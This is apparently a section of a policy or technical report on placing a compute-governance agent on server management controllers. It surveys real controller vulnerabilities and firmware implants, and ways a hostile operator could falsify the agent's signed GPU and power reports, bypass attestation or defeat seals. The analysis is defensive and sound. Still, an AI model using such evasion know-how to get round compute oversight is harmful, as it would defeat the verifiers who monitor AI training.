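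CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in HPE's iLO 4, let an outsider get past the login and run code on the controller. Moore calls it the most exploited iLO flaw and says attackers used it in 2017 and 2018. In 2018 the JungleSec ransomware also used management controllers to get into companies' servers. The iLO 4 case shows that criminals attack controllers when they have an easy way in, although the example site would not have iLO 4, which HPE sold with servers several generations older than the H100.

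NVIDIA's team found a memory error in the AMI firmware's login code that could let an intruder run code before entering a valid password. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys alongside them, so the team could recover the complete user database. Another function let a logged-in user read and write any part of the memory of the program that handles IPMI commands. NVIDIA reports that the functions used in these attacks were on by default.

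Eclypsium reported other flaws of this type in AMI's firmware that let an attacker run code without logging in, either through Redfish or from a compromised host.

Moore ran a similar attack on a physical iLO 4 server. Without logging in, Moore recovered the administrator password that HPE had set at the factory, and the password worked. The code that read it from a memory chip checked the size of the request but not who sent it, so a flaw in any program on the controller could expose secrets stored this way. The same record has a field for the server's license key.

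An intruder who can run code on the controller can misuse the agent's signing key, which identifies the controller to the verifier. If the key is in ordinary memory or flash, the intruder can copy it and then sign false reports from any computer. A separate security chip would prevent copying, but the intruder could still use the chip to sign false reports while the controller remained compromised.

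All three of the agent's jobs fail at this point. An intruder's code could report all 8,000 registered serial numbers after someone had removed half the GPUs, replace a training run's power readings with an idle server's, and skip the license check. Two outside checks would still work. The verifier could ask the GPUs to sign random numbers it supplies, although the intruder could block the replies, and it could read a sealed meter on the rack.

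Hostile operators have much more to gain here, because running their own code on the controller could let them disable an agent that firmware signing otherwise prevents them from removing. They also have an advantage over outsiders because they can start with administrator access.

Ordinary severity scores can understate the risk of attacks by a controller's own administrator. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18849* (2026) describes a flaw in the update process of IBM's OpenBMC firmware that lets an administrator run arbitrary code under certain conditions. The flaw's severity score is only 6.8, partly because the scoring system lowers the severity of any attack that requires high privileges. That makes sense for a company that trusts its administrators, but a verifier may rely on the controller to resist them.

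The same caution applies to Moore's totals. Most of the 123 findings require a valid login, and only four chains of flaws, in three vendors' firmware, began without one. That is some comfort to an ordinary company, but not to a verifier facing a hostile operator, because the operator can try all 123.

### Altered firmware that persists

An intruder's code normally disappears when the controller restarts, unless the intruder can store it where the controller will run it again. The clearest real example of code that survives a restart is iLOBleed, which the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported in 2021. iLOBleed is an implant, meaning malicious code hidden inside legitimate software, in this case the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controller.

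According to Moore, iLOBleed had been on infected machines since about 2020. Reinstalling the host's operating system did not remove it. When an administrator tried to upgrade the controller's firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. It could also wipe the host's disks on command.

The fake upgrade is especially worrying for a governance agent. Suppose the verifier learns of a flaw in the agent and asks the operator of the example site to install a new version. The next day, all 1,000 controllers report the new version number. If some had an implant like iLOBleed, they could still be running the old agent, or no agent at all, and their reports would look the same as those from the upgraded controllers.

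Firmware signing should stop a controller from accepting malicious firmware, but three flaws in Supermicro's controllers made it possible to bypass this check. The earliest, CVE-2024-10237, allowed a malicious image to pass validation, and Supermicro issued a fix. The security firm Binarly then found a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a separate flaw in the same validation process (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro has since patched both.

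heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that both of the 2025 flaws have a high severity rating and could give an attacker permanent access. SecurityWeek's *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* (2025) says there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

An operator with one of these controllers might have been able to replace the maker's firmware, including the agent, with a modified copy. Because the first patch could be bypassed, a rule requiring operators to install it would have given a verifier false assurance. A verifier should therefore want independent researchers to test a fix to the signature check before relying on that check again.

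An intruder may not need to alter the firmware. On about four generations of one vendor's controllers, Moore found that a backup file of the controller's settings could add code that ran at every start. The controller didn't check a signature on the file, and a reset didn't remove the code. Moore rated the flaw medium, but it could be more serious for an agent, because a fingerprint that covers only the firmware would still match the approved version. Attestation would also have to cover settings and startup files.

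Moore describes several other ways that update checks failed. One vendor's reflashing process appeared to rely on a checksum instead of a signature. Another vendor's controller read the key for checking signatures from a file that users could replace. In a third, the checking code had a memory error that a malicious file could trigger.

Persistent firmware defeats the same three jobs as temporary control, but the verifier can't recover remotely because it can't trust the version number, the update log or a restart. An inspector would have to read the flash chip with separate equipment and compare the contents with the maker's copy, or replace the chip. If each server took 30 minutes, checking the whole example site would take 500 hours, so only random sampling would be practical for routine checks.

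### Reach into the host

Dan Farmer, an early critic of IPMI, warned that the controller could take full control of the host, which could do nothing about it. He was writing about the design, but researchers have since demonstrated this on several products.

Nvidia's team used its control of the AMI firmware to open a command line on the host without a host password. The test machine's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was off. Enabling Secure Boot would have done little to stop the team, which also used the controller to change the host's stored firmware settings and confirmed that it could turn Secure Boot off.

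Other researchers have accessed the host's memory directly. In 2019, Czarny, Gazet and Guinet used an iLO 4 controller to recover encryption keys from a computer that the NotPetya malware had locked. Another researcher read host memory through Dell's iDRAC the same year. Moore's history of the field includes both cases.

Moore had mixed results in running code on the host from the controller. Moore considers this easy on HPE's controllers once an intruder has control of them. On Supermicro machines with ASPEED chips, Moore came close but did not finish, and host settings that restrict which memory a device can reach sometimes interfered. Moore concludes from the whole project that the firmware is hard to reach and that the host is even harder to reach.

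Some products let the controller reach the host by design. Dell's controllers provide small disk volumes containing software that the host runs before its operating system starts. An intruder in the controller might be able to replace that software. On servers with AMD processors, Moore found commands from six vendors that can change the processor's power limit or slow its memory. The firmware lists these commands as open to ordinary users, though devices may enforce a stricter rule.

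None of the agent's jobs depends directly on the host, but a useful cross-check does. A verifier might compare the controller's GPU list with the one from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which runs on the host. An intruder who can get from the controller to the host could falsify both lists and make them match. The two agents therefore don't provide independent evidence, even though they run on separate computers.

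The operator may face the larger risk. A server training a model holds the model's parameters in memory, and an intruder who can read that memory may be able to steal them. A governance agent adds code and usually another network connection to the controller, and either could contain new flaws. Even a cooperative operator could have good reason to refuse such an agent, especially one that accepts commands from outside. An agent that only sends reports and opens no network port of its own would be easier to defend.

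### What attackers have used and what researchers have demonstrated

| Case | Use in real attacks | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| HPE CVE-2017-12542 | Yes, in 2017 and 2018 | Code on the controller without a login |
| iLOBleed | Yes, from about 2020 | Fake firmware upgrades and wiped disks |
| AMI CVE-2024-54085 | Yes, listed by CISA in June 2025 | Administrator account without a login |
| Supermicro's two 2025 flaws | No evidence as of September 2025 | Malicious firmware that passes validation |
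| Nvidia's study of AMI firmware | Laboratory only | Control of the controller and the host |
| Moore's 2026 study | Laboratory only | Code on physical controllers |

The real attackers wanted access, ransom or destruction. None of these cases involved false GPU counts or power readings, which is unsurprising because no regulator relies on them yet. The cases are strong evidence that outsiders can take over controllers in service, but weaker evidence about how well someone could deceive a verifier for months. iLOBleed is the closest example of such deception, since it was built to deceive administrators about the firmware version.

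The lack of known attacks on Supermicro's controllers is only mildly reassuring. NVIDIA points out that controllers often run outside a company's normal security monitoring, so an intrusion could easily go unnoticed. A hostile operator that exploited a flaw on its own servers would also have no reason to report the attack, and there would be no victim whose security team might investigate.

Laboratory results can turn into attacks quickly. AMI's flaw went from public disclosure to CISA's list in about three months. After Moore's talks in August 2026, Kerner (2026) reported in *Out of band, out of mind* that runZero had released OOBscan, an open-source tool that searches for vulnerable controllers. Operators can use it to find their own weak machines, but Moore described it as also partly automating the steps to exploit some of the flaws. Moore left other details out of the talks while vendors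 prepared fixes.

### OpenBMC and open source as a remedy

A verifier would probably prefer OpenBMC to other firmware because its code is public. On September 15, 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an intruder bypass the login and gain higher privileges.

Moore's August slides mention two OpenBMC flaws. In one, the controller could check a login against a leftover default value instead of the user's password. In the other, an existing session could switch to a different account. If someone entered such a controller without a password, an agent running on it would face failures such as unauthorized shutdowns.

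In 2021, Google's researchers found a similar flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI login, which received the maximum severity score of 10. According to the security company Intruder, an attacker could use it to bypass authentication and take full control of the system. OpenBMC's developers fixed that flaw, but the login procedure still had critical mistakes in 2026, despite the public code and the earlier warning.

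There were also flaws outside IPMI. Eclypsium describes a memory error in a small network discovery program that OpenBMC includes by default, and a flaw in bmcweb, the Redfish web server, that developers found by fuzzing while fixing another flaw. Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes.

Publishing OpenBMC's code doesn't make it secure, because someone still has to check it. Many companies use OpenBMC, and each may assume that another has reviewed the less interesting parts. For example, few people want to work on the old IPMI login code, even though everyone includes it.

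Keeping code closed hasn't worked better, though. Nvidia's team found its 18 flaws without the source code. AMI's source code leaked in a 2021 ransomware breach, and Eclypsium analyzed the leaked material. HPE's unusual firmware format slowed Moore down but didn't prevent him from running code on an iLO controller.

With open-source firmware, a verifier can hire its own reviewers, build the image itself, and check that the result matches what the operator installed. It can also remove programs that the agent doesn't need. An OpenBMC agent gets its readings over D-Bus and can send them through its own encrypted connection, so a governance image could leave out network IPMI, which would have avoided the September flaws. On a closed product, the verifier would have to trust that the maker's "off" setting really turned IPMI off.

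These benefits apply only to the image that the verifier has reviewed. H3C and Nvidia sell systems with their own versions of OpenBMC, and IBM's 2026 bulletins cover its own releases. A fix to the public code doesn't protect any of those servers until its vendor has built and signed an update.

### Is the controller unsuitable or only neglected?

This record could be read as showing that nobody should trust a management controller with governance. The flaws affect all the major families and go back at least 13 years. Three vendors' code had the same missing check, which suggests a shared way of working rather than one careless programmer. Supermicro's first attempt to fix its signature validation failed. The example site's servers would probably share one firmware version, so a single flaw could expose all 1,000 controllers at once, and adding more controllers would not make the site safer.

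The controller may instead be insecure because it has been neglected, in which case ordinary engineering would improve it. Much of the evidence supports this. Built-in passwords, shared keys, missing memory protections and unsigned backup files are well-known mistakes with known fixes, and other kinds of computers solved most of them long ago. Where vendors did take care, Moore's attacks sometimes failed. In one case, a suspected weakness in web sessions proved harmless because the controller used the chip's hardware random-number generator. Moore also found fewer command-injection flaws than in earlier years.

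The simplest improvement is to turn IPMI off and use only Redfish, which Moore says would remove most of the exposed code. That wouldn't be enough alone, because the AMI flaw on CISA's list was in Redfish, and Moore found five more flaws in vendors' Redfish and web software. One of those five gave an outsider complete control without a login.

The argument that neglect explains the controllers' weakness is stronger for cooperative and careless operators. Their main threat is an outsider who must break in over the network, and removing services, adding memory protections and using separate keys all make that harder. A hardened image would still have flaws, but it could plausibly make the controller as secure as other computers that companies already trust with valuable data.

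The skeptical reading is more convincing when the operator is hostile, at least for controllers now in service. Their makers designed them to obey the administrator and tend to treat flaws that require an administrator login as less urgent. The operator can test attacks on its own machines for as long as it likes, with AI tools like those Moore used, and needs only one that works. Better engineering could reduce this advantage, but the makers would have to treat the server's owner as a possible attacker, which few of their customers have asked for.

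Before relying on a particular controller, a verifier could give two teams a month each, about the length of Moore's main research effort, to attack its hardened image on real servers. One team would get only a network connection, and the other would get administrator passwords and permission to install firmware. If only the second team managed to change the agent's reports, the controller might be good enough for a voluntary scheme at cooperative sites. The verifier would still have to treat the reports as the operator's statements and check them against GPU signatures, rack meters and inspections.

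## Protecting the agent from the server's owner

Ordinary controller security protects a server's owner from outsiders. A governance agent may have to keep working while the owner attacks it, and the owner has the administrator password and controls both the host and the building. The security company NCC Group says cloud platforms can often discount physical attacks because their data centers should be secure facilities. For a verifier, that security is a problem because it keeps inspectors out and gives a hostile operator privacy to tamper with the servers.

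### Administrator functions

An administrator can install firmware, restore factory settings, load a saved configuration and change the controller's network address. These are all normal maintenance tasks, but any of them could remove or disconnect the agent.

The defense is firmware that rejects a few such requests even from an administrator. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* describes a similar but narrower restriction. Lenovo's software uses a special account to configure the controller from the host, and a setting prevents that account from managing users, restoring factory settings, or backing up and restoring a configuration. A governance image would apply similar limits to the administrator's account. Operators would still need some kind of reset to recover from bad settings, but it would have to leave the agent and its signing key in place.

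### The channel from the host to the controller

Those limits would be of little use if the owner could bypass them from the host. The host sends commands to the controller over an internal connection, usually the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) channel, and many controllers don't require a password on it. Moore found that OpenBMC runs every command from this channel with administrator rights. HPE's iLO 4 has its own host channel with an automatic login, which gives a program with root privileges on the host full control of the controller. Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* warns that a host user with access to the KCS channel can create controller accounts and change passwords.

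Server makers also provide ways to close the channel. On Lenovo's controllers, an administrator can disable it permanently or limit it to a few minutes during firmware updates. OpenBMC has a mode that accepts host commands only until the server finishes its startup tests. According to Moore, companies that rent out whole servers turn the channel off because any customer with root privileges could otherwise take over the controller.

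Closing the channel works well against tenants but not against owners, because the administrator chooses the setting. Intel, for example, lets any authenticated controller administrator change it. A governance image would have to keep the channel closed permanently, which would be less convenient because one of Lenovo's management tools needs it open.

### Pantsdown

Closing the command channel doesn't help if the host can write directly to the controller's memory. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), the public disclosure of a flaw nicknamed Pantsdown, explains that ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips contain hardware bridges between the host and the controller. Developers use them to recover a controller with broken firmware, and several are on by default when the chip starts. Unless the firmware closes them, anyone with root privileges on the host can, without a controller password, read and change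 the controller's memory, replace its firmware, or disable it until the server loses mains power.

The flaw affected OpenBMC and firmware from AMI and Supermicro. The bridges are part of the chip, so a firmware update can close them but not remove them. On one bridge, the obvious setting blocks writes but still allows reads, which is enough to copy a signing key from the controller's memory. A more complete block also stops the host from configuring some of its serial ports and other functions. OpenBMC therefore made the fix optional, so that each server model's developers could decide what to turn off.

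The fix was slow to reach some servers. Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown* describes a test on a server with the latest firmware from Quanta's website, which dated from April 2019. The researchers altered the controller's running web server and gained full control of the controller. They told Quanta in October 2021. The company later said it had fixed the flaw, but it gave the new firmware only to its customers.

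At the example site, an owner could use a flaw like this on all 1,000 servers without opening any of them. The verifier should therefore test each server model for open bridges before approving it. IBM wrote a program for this and intended server makers to include it in their firmware tests. The 2019 research covered only the AST2400 and AST2500 chips, so newer controllers need testing too.

### Verified boot and rollback protection

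An owner with physical access can also rewrite the controller's flash chip using separate equipment. Verified boot is the main defense, because it stops the controller from starting altered firmware. Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, set out a design for OpenBMC that an IBM server team later implemented:

1. Permanent code in the AST2600 loads a small boot program and checks its signature. The public keys for this check are in memory that the factory can write only once.
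2. The small boot program contains another public key, which it uses to check the main boot program.
3. The main boot program checks the Linux kernel and the initial file system.

An owner who changed any of these parts would need the matching secret key to sign the new version. But the chain ends with the initial file system, so it might not cover an agent stored elsewhere in flash. Developers could extend it by having the kernel check the main file system against a signed hash.

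Engel's design also has options that help owners take control of their servers. One lets an owner replace the key used to check everything after the small boot program. Another uses a jumper, a small physical switch on the circuit board, to skip some of the checks during repairs. Both require physical access to the server, which keeps out remote intruders but not the owner. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, which documents an open-source root-of-trust chip, similarly distinguishes the chip's creator, which is permanent, from its owner, which can change. A governance scheme would need to add the verifier as a third party.

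One option is to let the owner take control but make the change visible. In Engel's design, the boot program records the owner's key and the jumper position in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign a record of how the controller started. The owner could then run other firmware but couldn't pass it off as the approved version. That may be enough for an agent that only reports, but one that withholds power needs stricter protection, because an owner who can install other firmware can leave out the license check.

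Verified boot alone would accept old firmware with a genuine signature, so the controller also needs rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in secure memory (Petrie and Aarne).

These checks can also contain mistakes. Supermicro's fixes for the two signature-check flaws disclosed in September 2025 were incomplete. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports that the security firm Binarly bypassed both fixes, in one case even with the hardware root of trust turned on. Supermicro released new fixes in January 2026, and Binarly concluded that these work and also block downgrades to the vulnerable versions. But Supermicro did not replace its signing keys. On one of the two boards tested, the new check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, where someone with root privileges might be able to bypass it.

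A well-equipped owner could attack the check physically. Petrie and Aarne note that disturbing a chip's voltage at precisely the right moment can make a signature check pass when it should fail. Chip designers can reduce the risk by repeating important steps and comparing the results. The Open Compute Project's secure boot principles include resistance to such disturbances, but a verifier would want an independent laboratory to test the actual controller.

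### One attestation exchange

Verified boot takes place inside the server, so the verifier needs attestation to learn which firmware started. On some Nvidia systems, a separate root-of-trust chip measures the controller's firmware and signs the result. NVIDIA documents how to request these measurements over Redfish for the controller in a network switch tray. With similar hardware at the example site, the verifier could check server 417 as follows:

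1. The verifier generates a random 256-bit number, the challenge, and sends it to the controller with a request for measurements.
2. The root-of-trust chip gathers its hashes of the controller's firmware and settings.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with the challenge, using a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The controller sends the signed reply and the chip's certificates to the verifier.
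5. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, that this chip is the one registered for server 417, and that the signature covers the right challenge.
6. The verifier compares each hash with an approved list.

The result might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Part | Hash in the reply | Approved hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-of-trust firmware | 5b0e | 5b0e | Match |
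| Boot programs | 91c4 | 91c4 | Match |
| Kernel and file system, including the agent | c27a | c27a | Match |
| Settings | e813 | 40df | Mismatch |

A server may start the approved firmware but with settings that differ from the approved ones. Someone may have reopened the host channel, or an administrator may only have changed the time zone. The developers should measure only the settings that could affect the agent, to avoid investigating harmless changes.

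The challenge has to be new each time to prevent replays. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* tells the client to generate a new number for every request, but HPE makes the number optional in its version of the request. A verifier should therefore always supply one and reject any reply that doesn't include it.

Someone also has to maintain the approved list. NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for several components, including the controller. If a governance agent had 48 firmware releases a year, its developers would have to publish 48 sets of hashes, and the verifier would have to decide how long to accept each older release.

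### What a valid signature leaves open

The exchange shows which software started, but the owner may have changed it since. When Eclypsium's researchers altered the Quanta controller's web server in memory, they left the copy in flash unchanged, so a measurement taken at startup would still have matched. Restarting the controller would remove the altered code, but an owner with the same access could put it back.

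False inputs are an even harder problem. Suppose a GPU in server 417 is drawing 700 watts while training a model, but the owner has altered the second controller on the GPU baseboard to report 60 watts. The approved agent receives the false reading, adds the verifier's challenge and signs the report. The report then has correct certificates, signature and firmware hashes but a false power reading.

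Rahman and Tajdari assume a hostile operator can't do this, and list three protections their training detector would need in practice. The table applies them to an agent on the controller.

| Requirement | What existing controllers can offer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper-resistant path for reading the counters | Very little, because readings pass through GPU firmware, circuit-board wiring and sometimes a second controller | GPUs that sign their own readings for the verifier, or a sealed enclosure around the whole path |
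| An authenticated channel to the verifier | Signed reports, if the controller has a TPM or root-of-trust chip that the agent can use | Agent software that includes fresh challenges in its reports |
| Secure boot of the monitoring software | Verified boot on suitable controllers | A boot chain and attestation that also cover the agent, its classifier and its settings |

The authenticated channel is probably the easiest to provide. The verifier could send a challenge once an hour rather than for every reading, and the agent could include it in a numbered, signed summary each minute. That would take 1,440 signatures a day per server, which even a slow security chip could produce. The numbering would show whether any summaries were missing, and the challenge would stop the owner from replaying readings from an earlier, permitted job.

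Secure boot has to cover the classifier as well as the agent's main program. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator could otherwise replace the classifier with one that labels all work as inference.

The tamper-resistant path is the main obstacle for existing servers. A GPU that supports SPDM can sign a fingerprint of its firmware, but that signature doesn't cover its power readings. Ansari also quotes a RAND report as saying that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." A firmware update might enable some GPUs to sign readings, but Nvidia would have to write and sign the update.

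### Which controllers already have these defenses

The AST2500 has no built-in check like the one in Engel's design, and a software update can't add a hardware root of trust. A server with this chip would need a separate root-of-trust chip or a replacement controller card, if its board accepts one. Without either, a hostile owner could rewrite the flash, and the verifier could not reliably detect the change remotely.

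A verifier can't assume that a server has verified boot just because it has an AST2600. The chip has the necessary hardware, but the server maker must write its keys into the chip and enable the check. Engel's design treats the TPM as optional, so some boards may be able to check firmware but not prove the result to anyone else. The software is also fairly recent. OpenBMC gained support for signing the first boot program in 2023, and the standard boot software gained support for recording these signatures in a TPM in its first release of 2024.

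A maker that left the key memory blank might be able to supply a tool for writing the keys at the data center. That would preserve the main advantage of a retrofit, but the keys would be permanent, and a mistake could leave a controller unable to start.

Some other products already have more of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's systems with separate root-of-trust chips can attest the controller's firmware. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* describes controller chips with permanently stored keys that support secure boot and a device identity. HPE's controllers can return signed measurements from components such as a storage controller, and *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposed a way to add component attestation to OpenBMC. However, a controller that can relay a signed measurement from a storage controller can't necessarily provide one of its own firmware, so the verifier has to test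 both capabilities.

At the example site, the verifier should treat a controller's reports as unsigned until the complete exchange has worked on that server model, as with the GPUs' signatures.

### Ways around the controller

An owner can also bypass the agent without tampering with it. The agent's firmware can't stop the owner from using other electronics on the board to supply the power-on signal, or from moving the GPUs to a server with no agent.

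A rack power meter would easily detect a server that was running while its controller reported it as off. The controller's standby circuit might use a few tens of watts, while a busy eight-GPU server draws about 9 kilowatts. The owner could avoid that meter by moving the GPUs to another building, in which case the verifier would have to rely on challenges to the GPUs and on inspections.

The owner could also replace the controller. The new one wouldn't have the registered secret key, so it couldn't answer as server 417. But if the owner kept the original powered on elsewhere, it could still answer the verifier's challenges while the replacement ran the server. Attestation can't rule this out, because the signature doesn't show which circuit board the chip is attached to.

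The simplest attack is to cut the network connection, which can look like good security because NVIDIA recommends keeping controllers on isolated management networks, away from the internet. On such a network, the verifier's messages would normally pass through a machine that the operator runs. Signatures would reveal any changes to the messages, but the operator could still block the messages entirely. An expiring license would eventually shut the server down, at least if the agent still controlled the power. If the agent could only report, the verifier would have to rely on the seven-day inspection rule.

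### Seals and inspections

Ansari's survey covers six verification methods and rates only physical inspection as fully deployable today. Its main drawback is the labor it requires. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing two tools from nuclear monitoring: seals that show whether someone has opened an enclosure, and cameras that record continuously. Most data centers already have cameras. Some older seals can be defeated, but defeating hundreds of them without leaving a trace would be much harder.

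Ansari argues that even a government could not economically alter thousands of AI chips one by one. That argument is much weaker for controllers, because an owner could work on the circuit board instead of inside a chip. If each server at the example site took an hour, one technician could alter all 1,000 in about half a working year. The cost would be tiny compared with the site's $200 million of GPUs, so the verifier has to rely on detecting the tampering.

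Petrie and Aarne consider evidence of tampering sufficient for checking how chips were used. To guarantee that nobody will misuse chips, they would want an enclosure that permanently disables the chips when someone breaks in. A seal on a controller's case doesn't disable the chips, so an owner who breaks it and bypasses the license check can run the server until an inspector arrives.

How soon the inspector arrives therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the owner breaks every seal at the example site and starts an unlicensed training run, which would reach the EU's threshold in about 36 days. If surprise visits happen at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that nobody visits in time is about 30%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a visit every 12 days on average.

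The owner could break fewer seals, but the training would take longer, about a year with 100 of the 1,000 servers. An inspector who checked 30 seals at random on a single visit would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 100 broken ones. These figures assume that the owner can't repair or counterfeit the seals.

Repairs would make inspections less reliable, because technicians replacing about eight GPUs a week would often have to break seals. The operator would need spare numbered seals and a record of each repair, and someone would have to check the camera footage for changes that weren't part of the repair. If the verifier can't review all the footage, it should inspect recently repaired servers more often than the rest.

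### The operator's objection

A law-abiding operator has good reasons to object to an agent with this much protection. NVIDIA describes controllers as "a potential compromise plane," and the agent would add an outside party's code to one. The measures that stop a hostile owner from removing the agent would also stop an honest owner from removing it during a security emergency. If the agent crashed a server, the operator would be accountable to its customers.

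Governments may also object to foreign control of their computers, and Ansari argues that better engineering alone can't resolve that conflict.

Petrie and Aarne's design goals address some of these concerns. The goals include open-source designs without hidden surveillance or control functions, and a way for third parties to verify the installed system. A controller agent could meet these goals fairly well if the operator could build its firmware from public code and compare hashes. The agent could also send its signed reports through a gateway where the operator could read them before they left the site. It would accept challenges and licenses from outside but no other commands.

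Deciding who should sign firmware updates is harder. If the verifier alone can sign them, the operator has to trust that an update won't contain spyware or a shutdown command. Requiring the operator's signature too would solve that problem, but it would let a hostile operator block a security fix. A reasonable compromise is to require both signatures but set a deadline, after which the verifier stops accepting reports from the old version or renewing its licenses.

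Cost is a smaller obstacle. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that governance hardware should add no more than 1–2% to costs in typical cases, or 5% where regulations require it. One percent of the example site's GPU cost is $2 million, or $2,000 per server. That might cover a new controller card in each machine but would leave less for frequent inspections.

The table shows what an agent could offer the verifier for each type of operator, assuming existing GPUs and a controller that supports verified boot and attestation.

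| | Cooperative operator | Careless operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting GPUs | A reliable daily list, with help to explain gaps | A useful list, but with silent servers and a risk of interference by tenants or intruders | The operator's own claim, unless the GPUs sign challenges and inspectors confirm where they are |
| Reporting use | Good evidence of how busy the GPUs are | Useful evidence with gaps and outdated readings | Weak evidence, because the agent can sign false readings |
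| Withholding power | A safeguard against accidental use without a license | Usually effective, though an intruder could stop lawful servers | A delay and perhaps some evidence of tampering, but no guarantee that the GPUs stay off |
| Main additional checks | Attestation after each update | Regular attestation and a deadline for silent servers | Rack meters, seals and frequent surprise inspections |
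| Likely objection | An outside party's code could create new security flaws | Updates and inspections take staff time | The same security and sovereignty concerns, whether sincere or not |

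## Keeping controller firmware patched across a fleet

Attestation can show a verifier which firmware a controller is running, but researchers may later find flaws in firmware that the verifier has approved. The operator then has to install a fix on every server, which could easily take several months at the example site. Until a server has the fix, an intruder or the operator itself could use the flaw to interfere with the agent on it.

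### How long a fix takes to reach a server

The delay is the time it takes for the firmware supplier to write a fix, the server maker to adapt it to its own models and release it, and the operator to install it. AMI's login flaw CVE-2024-54085, the one on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, is a useful test case because many companies sell servers with AMI's firmware.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how long the supplier, AMI, took to patch the flaw. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, AMI reserved a number for the flaw on November 28, 2024, and published it 103 days later, on March 11, 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMI had patches ready by that day. Companies sometimes reserve numbers before they need them, so 103 days is only a rough estimate of how long AMI took.

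The server makers then released their updates over about six weeks.

| Date | Event | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2025 | AMI releases its fix | 0 |
| March 20 | HPE updates its Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing | 9 |
| March 28 | NetApp publishes its first advisory | 17 |
| April 17 | Lenovo releases its update | 37 |
| About April 23 | News sites report ASUS updates for four boards | About 43 |
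| June 25 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 106 |
| July 16 | Deadline for US federal agencies to act | 127 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Network World gives April 17 for Lenovo, but The Hacker News reported in March that Lenovo had already released updates, perhaps for other models. ASUS's files are dated March 12 to March 28, but the company seems to have posted them shortly before Field Effect's *ASUS issues own patch for severe AMI MegaRAC vulnerability* (2025) appeared on April 23. ASUS's delay was therefore between one day and six weeks. NetApp (2025) still marked its advisory as interim on April 9. A verifier comparing server makers should use the date when customers could first download a working update.

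An operator also has to work out which of its servers have the flaw. Dell confirmed that its servers don't, because they run its own iDRAC firmware, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) responds to the same AMI advisory but covers a different flaw, in the host's startup firmware. Even a large operator may have to ask the manufacturer. After an earlier set of controller flaws, Cloudflare asked Quanta whether its firmware already had the fixes. Only some versions did, so Cloudflare tested a new patch and installed it on the affected controllers.

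There appear to be no public figures on how quickly operators install controller updates. The closest figures cover all kinds of technology. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, presumably counting only the flaws they fixed. Operators may well do worse with controllers, because updating them takes downtime and many companies don't monitor them closely.

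### Three IPMI defects from 2013

Some weaknesses remain however promptly the operator installs updates. In 2013, researchers drew attention to three defects in IPMI:

- **Hash disclosure:** A controller sends a hash based on an account's password to anyone who starts a login with a valid username, so an attacker can test guesses elsewhere without locking the account.
- **Cipher zero:** One of the protocol's security options turns authentication off, so a valid username is enough to log in.
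- **Null authentication:** Some controllers accept a login with an empty username.

Operators can switch off the last two, but the IPMI 2.0 standard requires hash disclosure, so they can prevent it only by turning off IPMI logins.

Moore measured all three in 2026, on the public internet and in a sample of devices from companies' internal networks. The percentages in this table are shares of the devices that answered IPMI requests.

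| | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the count | 126,151 | 130,448 |
| Answered IPMI | 40,634 | 72,996 |
| Disclosed a password hash | 24,129 (59.4%) | 61,817 (84.7%) |
| Accepted an empty username | 7,614 (18.7%) | 3,239 (4.4%) |
| Completed a cipher-zero login | 697 (1.7%) | 1,576 (2.2%) |

In a separate count in July 2026, the data-center security company Lava found 36,872 controllers with IPMI open to the internet, and 24,650 of them, about two-thirds, disclosed hashes (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management systems*). Moore also has a second internet snapshot of 125,430 devices, of which 50,945 answered IPMI. Of those, 23,288 (46%) disclosed a hash.

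The three percentages differ mainly because the number of other devices that answered IPMI varied. The numbers of controllers disclosing hashes are within 6% of one another, so the figure of roughly 24,000 exposed controllers is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Why internet scans are a poor guide to AI data centers

A well-run AI data center keeps its controllers on a private network, where an internet scan can't reach them. Of the 126,151 devices in Moore's scan, only 66% were management controllers, and 22% were decoys that security researchers and companies run to attract attackers. Most of the rest were unidentified devices or equipment such as serial consoles and power units. Moore also warns that controllers that have stayed on the open internet for years may not be typical of those that were once there.

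The internal sample is a better guide, and its results are worse. Of its 130,448 devices, 47% disclosed a hash, compared with 19% of the 126,151 on the internet. The decoys explain only a little of the difference, because excluding them raises the internet figure only to about 25%. Perhaps administrators take less care with controllers they think nobody outside can reach.

Even so, the sample comes from ordinary corporate networks and includes many old HPE machines. The example site would have newer controllers and possibly a security team that looks after them. Some AI cloud companies examine their own controllers closely. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, from June 2026, credits the AI cloud company CoreWeave's in-house attack team with finding a serious flaw in Supermicro's firmware.

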